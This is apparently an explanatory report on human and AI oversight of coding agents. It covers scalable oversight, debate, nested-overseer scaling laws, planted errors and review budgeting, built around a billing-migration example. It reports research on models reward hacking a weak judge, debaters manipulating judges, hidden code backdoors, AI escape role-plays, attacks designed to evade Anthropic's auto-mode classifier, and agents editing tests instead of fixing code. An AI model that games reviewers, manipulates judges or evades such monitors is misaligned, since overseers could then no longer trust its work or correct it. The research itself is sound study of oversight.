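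Accuracy rose at every level. In mathematics, it rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83%, 91% and then 94%. In English reading, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and then 67%. Results in three other subjects, where testing stopped at the second level, showed the same pattern.

Much of this gain came from having more people work on each question. Wen and colleagues estimated that a second-level critique takes about as much total effort as five separate answers, so they compared it with a majority vote among five answers. The vote achieved more than half of the gain in every subject and nearly 90% of it in two. Critiques added something beyond the vote, but less than the raw figures suggest. The last step in mathematics, from 91% to 94%, is a difference of two questions out of 64.

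In the second part, participants judged chains of answers and critiques written by two Qwen models on questions that were hard for the participants. The table shows the percentage of questions participants got right.

| Subject and model | Answering alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
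| Mathematics, larger model | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, smaller model | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, larger model | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

The first level of AI help made a large difference, and the levels above it made little. Accuracy fell between the last two levels in three of the four rows, but only by one to three questions if each figure covers 64 questions, as in the first part. People were usually more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging, by up to 8.6 points, but slightly less accurate in two of the twelve comparisons.

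These participants could also use the original question and the earlier answers, so they had more information than someone who sees only the top layer's report. The experiment shows that AI critiques can help people who still examine the problem themselves, but it doesn't show that people can stop examining it.

Chains made up entirely of AI models gained little. On harder questions, Wen and colleagues found that when both outputs passed up to the next level were wrong, further review rarely corrected them. In those cases, a Qwen model reached the right answer about 1% of the time at each level, while a Gemma model did so 14% of the time at the first level and 3% at the third. Both models are small and date from 2024, so stronger ones may recover more often.

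### How many steps should a chain of overseers have?

Nested oversight is a different kind of chain. People trust a weak AI system and use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, they use the stronger system to oversee one that is stronger again, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model each step as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They give both players Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. If the overseer's rating at the game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

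1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. A model's rating at a particular game differs from its rating for general ability, because the model may be better at spotting a trick than at devising one.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. The same formula applies to a clean chain, but here the number of steps also affects the risk at each one. With more steps, each overseer faces an opponent only slightly more capable than itself, but there are more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues find the best number of steps by calculating the product for every length from one to twenty.

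A simplified case shows the trade-off. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, for overseers and opponents alike. Let D be the total gap in general ability and a the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability

[1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

The table sets D at 400.

| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Overseer has no advantage |
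|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 10 | 31% | under 0.1% |

Extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer, and then only up to a point. They can help a great deal when the gap is large: with a gap of 1,200 points and an advantage of 800, the chance of success rises from 9% with one step to 83% with seven. If the overseer has no advantage, crossing the whole gap in a single step gives the best chance of success, even if that chance is poor.

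Engels and colleagues then had AI models play four games and used the results to estimate how well the best chain would do across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
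| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks best of the four, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

Only AI models played these games, and only in single steps. The rates for whole chains come from the formula, which assumes that steps are independent and that errors are never corrected later, so a failure at any step counts as a failure of the whole chain. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink.

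### Does debate help human judges?

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is close to what people do when they decide whether to accept one model's answer. The billing engineer is in a consultancy whenever she asks the agent to justify its own code.

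The early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't make people significantly better at answering questions about long texts. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In consultancy, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

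*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people, with 507 judges across five conditions. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

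Debate evidently helped, but the judges' final accuracy was still only about 58%. They also started below 50%, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Their confidence was somewhat informative. People were right in 75% of the judgments they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these were only about a quarter of the total.

Some judges then went through another layer of review, a discussion with other judges who had read the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models instead, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In this experiment, nearly all of the improvement came from the debate rather than the extra layer.

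AI judges responded quite differently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus became less accurate, mainly because panels that started with a correct majority did worse after discussion. Many oversight experiments use a weak model in place of a person because it is cheaper, but these results cast doubt on whether its results predict how people would do.

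People can also be swayed by how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing designed to stay in judges' minds. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. The side using these techniques was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the techniques won votes without making judges more accurate.

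Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But a system trained to win debates could find more effective manipulations than these.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the software example, the critic knew where the flaw was. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that critics often don't know, based on debates in which people were both the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

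An honest debater may be sure that the conclusion of a long argument is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge sees nearly the same exchange in both cases, and any step she checks will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of smaller primes. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of those two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why the flaw is so hard to find. They found the dishonest arguments in their physics debates harder to tell apart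 from honest ones.

Something similar could happen by accident in the billing job. Suppose the agent's argument that the migration is correct depends on 200 separate claims, and only the one about dates is false. If the engineer checks ten claims at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could fail only when at least 20 claims were false, the same ten checks would find a false claim in a bad argument about two-thirds of the time. Random checks therefore work much better when an argument can survive a few mistakes than when a single mistake can ruin it.

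Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by changing the critic's job. In their prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it disputes and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the debate continues until the question is simple enough for a person to judge.

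The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the flaw. In the billing example, it could give each of the 200 claims a 99% probability of being true. If the claims are independent and the argument needs all of them, the argument has about a 13% chance of holding. To save it, the prover has to show that particular probabilities are too low. If the prover can't tell which claims deserve more confidence, it loses, even though neither side knows where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation.

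But a correct argument can fail in the same way. If each of the 200 claims has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has an 82% chance of holding. The verdict then depends on whether each claim is 99% or 99.9% likely to be true, a finer distinction than most people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can find at least one stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. For software, the prover might supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one matters little.

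If a true conclusion has no stable argument, the method rejects it, which is an error of under-trust. This makes the method less useful, but it still protects against false conclusions. Nobody knows how much real work has stable arguments behind it. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and had to be corrected.

The theory also treats human judgment as an oracle, a source the debate can consult whose answers settle what is true. But a real engineer might look up the wrong library version. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for this with two error rates for each round, one for how often a check passes a false claim and one for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on both rates, which someone would have to measure for each kind of work.

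### What happens when an AI learns from its reviewer?

Developers want scalable oversight partly so that they can train AI systems on its verdicts. A reviewer's mistakes then also affect the system's later outputs, because training rewards whatever the reviewer accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this by training a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarding it when a weaker model judged its solution correct. The weaker model stood in for a human supervisor, and no people acted as judges.

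With the judge alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, although it never changed. Errors compounded in the strict sense, since accepting some made similar ones more common. Mitchell and colleagues warned that human approvals could create the same loop.

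Adding a critic largely prevented this and kept errors from compounding, at least in mathematics with this judge. When the model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

It did so only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer, and because the judge favoured length, the critic soon won on almost every problem, even when the solution was correct. The limit fixed that, but it can keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people share at least some of the weaknesses that a critic could learn to exploit, though nobody has run this training with human judges.

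### Does AI help work when the AI is wrong?

An overseer needs help most on the cases the AI gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested such help on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence in its answer. People recruited online saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

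The improvement came mostly from questions the model had got right, where people gained 17.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). Where the model was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.213), though a real gain is possible because the test covered only 122 questions in all. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. This resembles automation bias, and it means the help worked mainly by passing on the model's correct answers.

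The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones. The model answered the parts where its confidence was high, sent the rest to people, and combined the results. This seemed to raise accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages and 10 points on questions that required web searches, but it lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on a small number of questions. The participants also weren't experts, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions.

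Splitting the questions gave no improvement in any of the three sets that asked people to detect deception. The model produced parts about the conversations' topics, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could answer every part correctly without having a chance to notice the deception. A billing agent that divides its own review into checks of file names, syntax and row counts could similarly leave out time zones.

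## Which arrangements stop errors from building up?

An agent may leave time zones out of its own review, but a company can change how its engineer checks the work, which decisions reach her and what evidence she sees. Some changes help her catch a larger share of errors, so fewer enter the chain. Others reduce the number of new errors that each accepted error causes, or make later correction more likely. These last two effects matter most in very long chains, where uncorrected errors multiply only if they cause new ones faster than people or agents fix them.

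### Is it better to check an answer in parts?

Checking work in small parts should help people catch more errors, because each part is easier to judge. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who judged whether ten claims were true. Each claim combined three facts. For example, one claim about a trade agreement was true only if the agreement was a treaty, existed to extend world trade rules to services, and covered every member of the World Trade Organization. An AI system built on models that are now old gave advice that was right for seven of the ten claims.

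All participants judged each claim from documents, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group judged each claim as a whole. A second did the same, but its advice included the AI's verdict on each of the claim's three facts. A third had to judge the three facts one by one before seeing any advice. A fourth also did this, and rated how useful each document was, which was meant to make people read more carefully. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, and its last two columns average the results for individual claims.

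| How people checked | All ten claims | Seven claims where the AI was right | Three claims where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Whole claim, with the AI's verdict on each fact | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Fact by fact | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Fact by fact, rating each document | 62% | 74% | 32% |

He et al. conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. People who did so handled misleading advice better than people who saw the AI's verdicts on each fact without judging the facts first. But people who judged whole claims did just as well against wrong advice and accepted more of the right advice. Compared with judging whole claims, checking fact by fact worked better on two of the three misleading claims and worse on the third, so a different set of claims could easily have changed the result.

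Checking in parts is itself a chain, which is one likely reason it did poorly. Participants in the last two groups judged 73% of the individual facts correctly. Someone with that accuracy would get all three facts right only 39% of the time if the mistakes were independent, and wrongly judging one fact false is enough to reject a true claim. Rating the documents increased people's mental load and made their judgments of the facts less accurate. The half of participants who judged the facts best got 70% of their final answers right, compared with 58% for the other half, but they may just have been more careful throughout.

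### Can people fix a plausible plan?

A company could instead ask its engineer to make fewer, larger decisions, such as approving a plan before the agent starts. Correcting a mistake in the plan should prevent it from causing errors in later steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, but these aren't necessarily the plans with mistakes.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for simulated errands such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and three of its six starting plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it carried the plan out, some could do both and some neither.

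Participants also said whether they trusted each plan. They trusted the correct plans between 75% and 97% of the time, depending on the task and on what they could change, and distrusted the flawed plans between 3% and 27% of the time. People who trust nearly every tidy-looking plan would produce this pattern.

Editing helped with one of the three flawed plans, the currency plan, which put two transactions into a single step although the agent could take only one action per step. The agent never completed the task for people who couldn't edit the plan, and completed it 10% to 13% of the time for those who could. Editing did not improve the other two flawed plans, and it made all three correct plans worse on average. In the alarm task, which started with a correct plan, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time without editing and 75% to 82% with it.

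The agent almost always failed when a bad plan went uncorrected. It succeeded in 1.8% of cases with the lowest-rated plans, 59% with middling ones and 67% with the best. Most of the lowest-rated plans probably came from the currency errand, so the 1.8% may reflect that errand more than bad plans in general. Participants also couldn't go back and fix the plan once the agent had started.

Letting people correct the agent's actions as it worked helped with the trip, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. It succeeded about 22% of the time when people could step in and about 5% when they couldn't. But averaged over all six errands, success ranged only from 47% to 56% across the four versions, and the differences could be due to chance. Today's agents make better plans than GPT-3.5 did, but their remaining flaws may look just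 as plausible.

One participant suggested planning, testing, observing the result and then going back to the plan. For the billing job, that would mean converting a few old invoices before approving the plan for all of them. The engineer would then see a wrong month on a real invoice, which is much easier to notice than a missing sentence in a plan.

### Should a classifier approve the commands?

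Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk the classifier into a bad decision.

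Anthropic bases its case partly on the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and partly on real use. To study real use, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that allow it to use their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company), and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The rates of serious unrequested harm given earlier, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, count harm graded 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also had lower rates at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

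Sessions were not randomly assigned to modes, and looking only at flagged sessions could also make auto mode seem safer than it is. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If the systems flagged 1,000 sessions in manual mode but 2,625 in auto mode, because long unattended sessions set off more false alarms, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. The grading could also favour auto mode. If the grader misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will undercount the harm that the classifier let through.

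Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, but the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to evade detection.

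Ordinary overreach by a helpful agent may be harder to catch. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Under-trust was rare, as the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

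Handing approvals to a classifier requires trusting it, and people can misjudge it too. Its mistakes are less varied than people's. If one tired engineer misses a dangerous command, another may catch a similar one elsewhere, but a weakness in the classifier affects everyone who uses it. Because the classifier rarely blocks anything, its users also get little practice in noticing commands it should have blocked.

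Auto mode would not have helped with the billing company's date function, because its classifier doesn't examine edits to files inside the project. It skips them because people can review and undo them using version control, which records every change. It might, however, stop the agent from deleting the old database. This division is reasonable, since the automatic check covers what nobody can undo and people can correct the rest later, but it works only if somebody reviews the edits. Among business users, those on auto mode produce about 25% more code contributions, so the share containing an accepted error would have to fall by a fifth to keep the number of such contributions constant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

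### Does it help if people must answer for their checks?

People who expect to justify their approvals have a reason to read carefully before approving anything. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on this with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played marketing staff who accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop never closed. Some participants were told to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others were told that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

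People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and more complacent people accepted incorrect posts more often. Complacency made no clear difference to whether they accepted correct ones. If that holds in real work, accountability could reduce over-trust without adding much under-trust.

These experiments are weaker evidence than readers might expect from so many studies. The main analyses appear to be based on how accountable participants said they felt rather than on which instructions they read. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more carefully, whatever their manager tells them. The participants were also reading short scenarios, with no job or customers to lose. The earlier study of people who shared a monitoring task is better evidence because it measured what they did. They checked more when they expected individual feedback.

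Whether errors build up may depend on what people are held accountable for. In the last experiment, some participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedure, and others read that it would judge them on the result. Complacent people were more inclined to accept wrong output when judged on procedure, but not when judged on the result. Following a checklist can make people feel they have checked the output. But a company can hold someone accountable for results only if it discovers the errors and can trace them to the right approval. A date error from step 7 may surface only at step 31, when the monthly totals fail to match.

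### Planting errors on purpose

Airports test how well screeners catch threats without waiting for a real one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add images of bombs, guns and knives to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately whether they found the threat. Under European Union rules, those who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

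Planted threats also counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. But people raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Planting errors in an agent's output would therefore probably make an engineer reject more good work as well as more bad work.

Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88% of planted threats, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The screeners had trained for years to find these objects, so we can learn little about planting from the gap alone. Some of the threats may also have been easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that about 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If people learn to spot fakes, a high score is weak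 evidence that they would catch real threats.

Realistic errors are hard to make for written work too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them at once. Making better ones often meant deleting text, so that a careful reviewer would have to notice something important was missing. A company that plants only misspelt variable names won't learn whether its engineers would notice a missing time-zone conversion.

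Planted errors are most informative if the company also counts how often people reject correct outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked the verdicts of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of correct verdicts. At those rates, if 5% of an agent's outputs were wrong, people checking 1,000 outputs would catch 22 real errors and raise 95 false alarms. More than four in five objections would be mistaken, and each would take time to resolve.

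In a chain, a planted error could also become a real one. An airport's fake gun disappears from the screen, but a fake bug that an engineer approves could end up in the billing system, so the company should reveal and remove the bug before the agent takes another step.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who reaches her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Most experiments can't show how much this helps because they have no comparison group that sees the AI's advice first. In the standard design, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes, every participant gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and then answers again.

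The indirect evidence is mixed. In the pooled reanalysis of ten datasets, people usually kept their correct answer when the AI disagreed, but in the farming study, analysts who had already taken a side usually switched when the agent argued against them. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions made people think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow the wrong ones.

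The engineer can decide what a correct result looks like before she opens the agent's code. For example, she can take a minute to write down that an invoice issued at 12:10 a.m. on February 1 must stay in February. Reading the agent's explanation later can't change that requirement, and she can turn it into a test. Forming a complete judgment before seeing the code would mean writing the date function herself, which defeats the purpose of having an agent.

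### Which tests expose an old error?

A software test runs code on a known input and compares the output with an expected value. Tests are particularly useful for correcting errors later because a computer can repeat all of them after every step. If a change at step 31 causes an error, or reveals one from step 7, a failing test can show where to look. This feedback probably helped the software agents in Rahman and colleagues' data recover from their mistakes.

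A test's expected values have to come from outside the work being tested, unlike those in the billing agent's circular tests at step 20. If the engineer takes them from last February's invoices and the old system's reports, the same tests will fail. She should also prevent the agent from editing the tests, since an agent that can't fix a problem may change the test instead.

A proof checker is a program that verifies every logical step of a mathematical proof. It could confirm that the date function meets its specification for every possible date, which no set of tests can do. But someone has to write the specification, and if they wrongly write that the old system stored universal time, the checker will accept a proof that the faulty function is correct.

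Real-world results don't depend on anyone's specification, but they can take a long time to arrive. A customer may not complain about an invoice that falls in the wrong month until weeks after the company has switched off the old system. Some results never show whether a decision was right. If the farming cooperative extends its programme and productivity rises by 2%, the cause could be the programme or the weather. Discovering an error from its results also doesn't undo the damage, for example when an agent has deleted the wrong database.

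Work can also pass its tests and still be done badly. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that two AI systems with identical records of their work, including how often their answers pass verification, may differ in how many of those answers would satisfy an expert. In some settings, therefore, a minimum number of human evaluations is needed however many times the AI is run. For example, tests can show the billing engineer that the totals match, but not whether the next person to maintain the code will be able to understand it.

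### How should an engineer spend one hour on fifty steps?

If she divides sixty minutes equally, she has 72 seconds for each step. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model that helps her do better, based on the mathematics of searching for lost or hidden objects. If a step contains an error and finding it takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ).

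Let q be the chance that the step is wrong, and L the extra time that an error will cost if she misses it. Each minute of checking at first saves about qL/κ minutes of later work, and the saving shrinks as she goes on. With a fixed hour, she should keep checking each step until a further minute would save the same amount, μ, on all of them, and skip any step where even the first minute would save less. The time for a step that she does check is

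V = κ ln(qL/κμ).

The table applies this to the billing job with made-up numbers. Finding an error takes two minutes on average in the file-handling steps and five minutes in the others.

| Steps | Chance of an error | Cost of missing it | Minutes for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 that rename or format files | 1% | 10 minutes | 0 |
| 15 that write ordinary code | 5% | 1 hour | 0 |
| 4 that handle dates or money | 10% | 10 hours | 10.4 |
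| 1 that deletes the old database | 5% | 100 hours | 18.4 |

Missed errors will waste an average of 7.7 hours if she divides the hour equally and 1.4 hours if she follows the table. She accepts about 1.1 errors per job either way, so someone who only counted errors would see no improvement. But when she follows the table, nearly all the errors she accepts are ones that waste little time.

Making a step reversible can help more than checking it. Suppose she spends five minutes making and testing a backup, so that a wrong deletion would lose her one hour instead of a hundred. She no longer needs to check the deletion and can spend nearly 14 minutes on each of the four steps that handle dates or money. The expected time lost to missed errors falls to 1.1 hours.

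The order of checking also matters. The ten hours for a date error include fixing everything the agent later builds on it. She should check the date function before step 8 starts, when fixing it takes ten minutes, rather than in a review at the end.

She should also ask whether her review will help. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a review's priority should depend on the problem's likelihood and impact, the cost of reviewing, and whether the reviewer can act on the problem. If she knows little about time zones, spending ten minutes on the date function may achieve almost nothing, and a colleague should review it instead. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested a similar idea by ranking cases for human review under three sets of rewards. Ranking by both the stakes and the person's likely contribution beat ranking by the stakes alone under one set, mostly did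 at least as well under another, and had no consistent advantage under the third.

The weakest part of this calculation is q, which she has to guess. Lijo tested how a bad guess affects an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each financial brief. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond less sharply, but the mistake is also harmful in the model. If a worker can check for as long as seems worthwhile, believing an AI is ten times more reliable than it is leads to nearly five times the loss of believing it is ten times less reliable.

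An engineer who never looks at 45 of the 50 steps cannot discover that her guess about them was wrong. She could spend a few minutes checking some of them at random, but confirming a low error rate takes many checks. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the routine outputs are wrong, she would have to check about 300 of them without finding an error, which is every routine step in nearly seven such jobs.

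Random checks would also keep the engineer in practice. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a three-stage workflow in which experts have time for one review per period and the result is right only if every stage is right. A review can fix today's error, improve the reviewer's skill, and provide feedback that improves the AI. The review that prevents the most harm today is therefore not always the best choice over a year, and the engineer may sometimes do well to spend ten minutes on ordinary code that she would skip if she followed the table.
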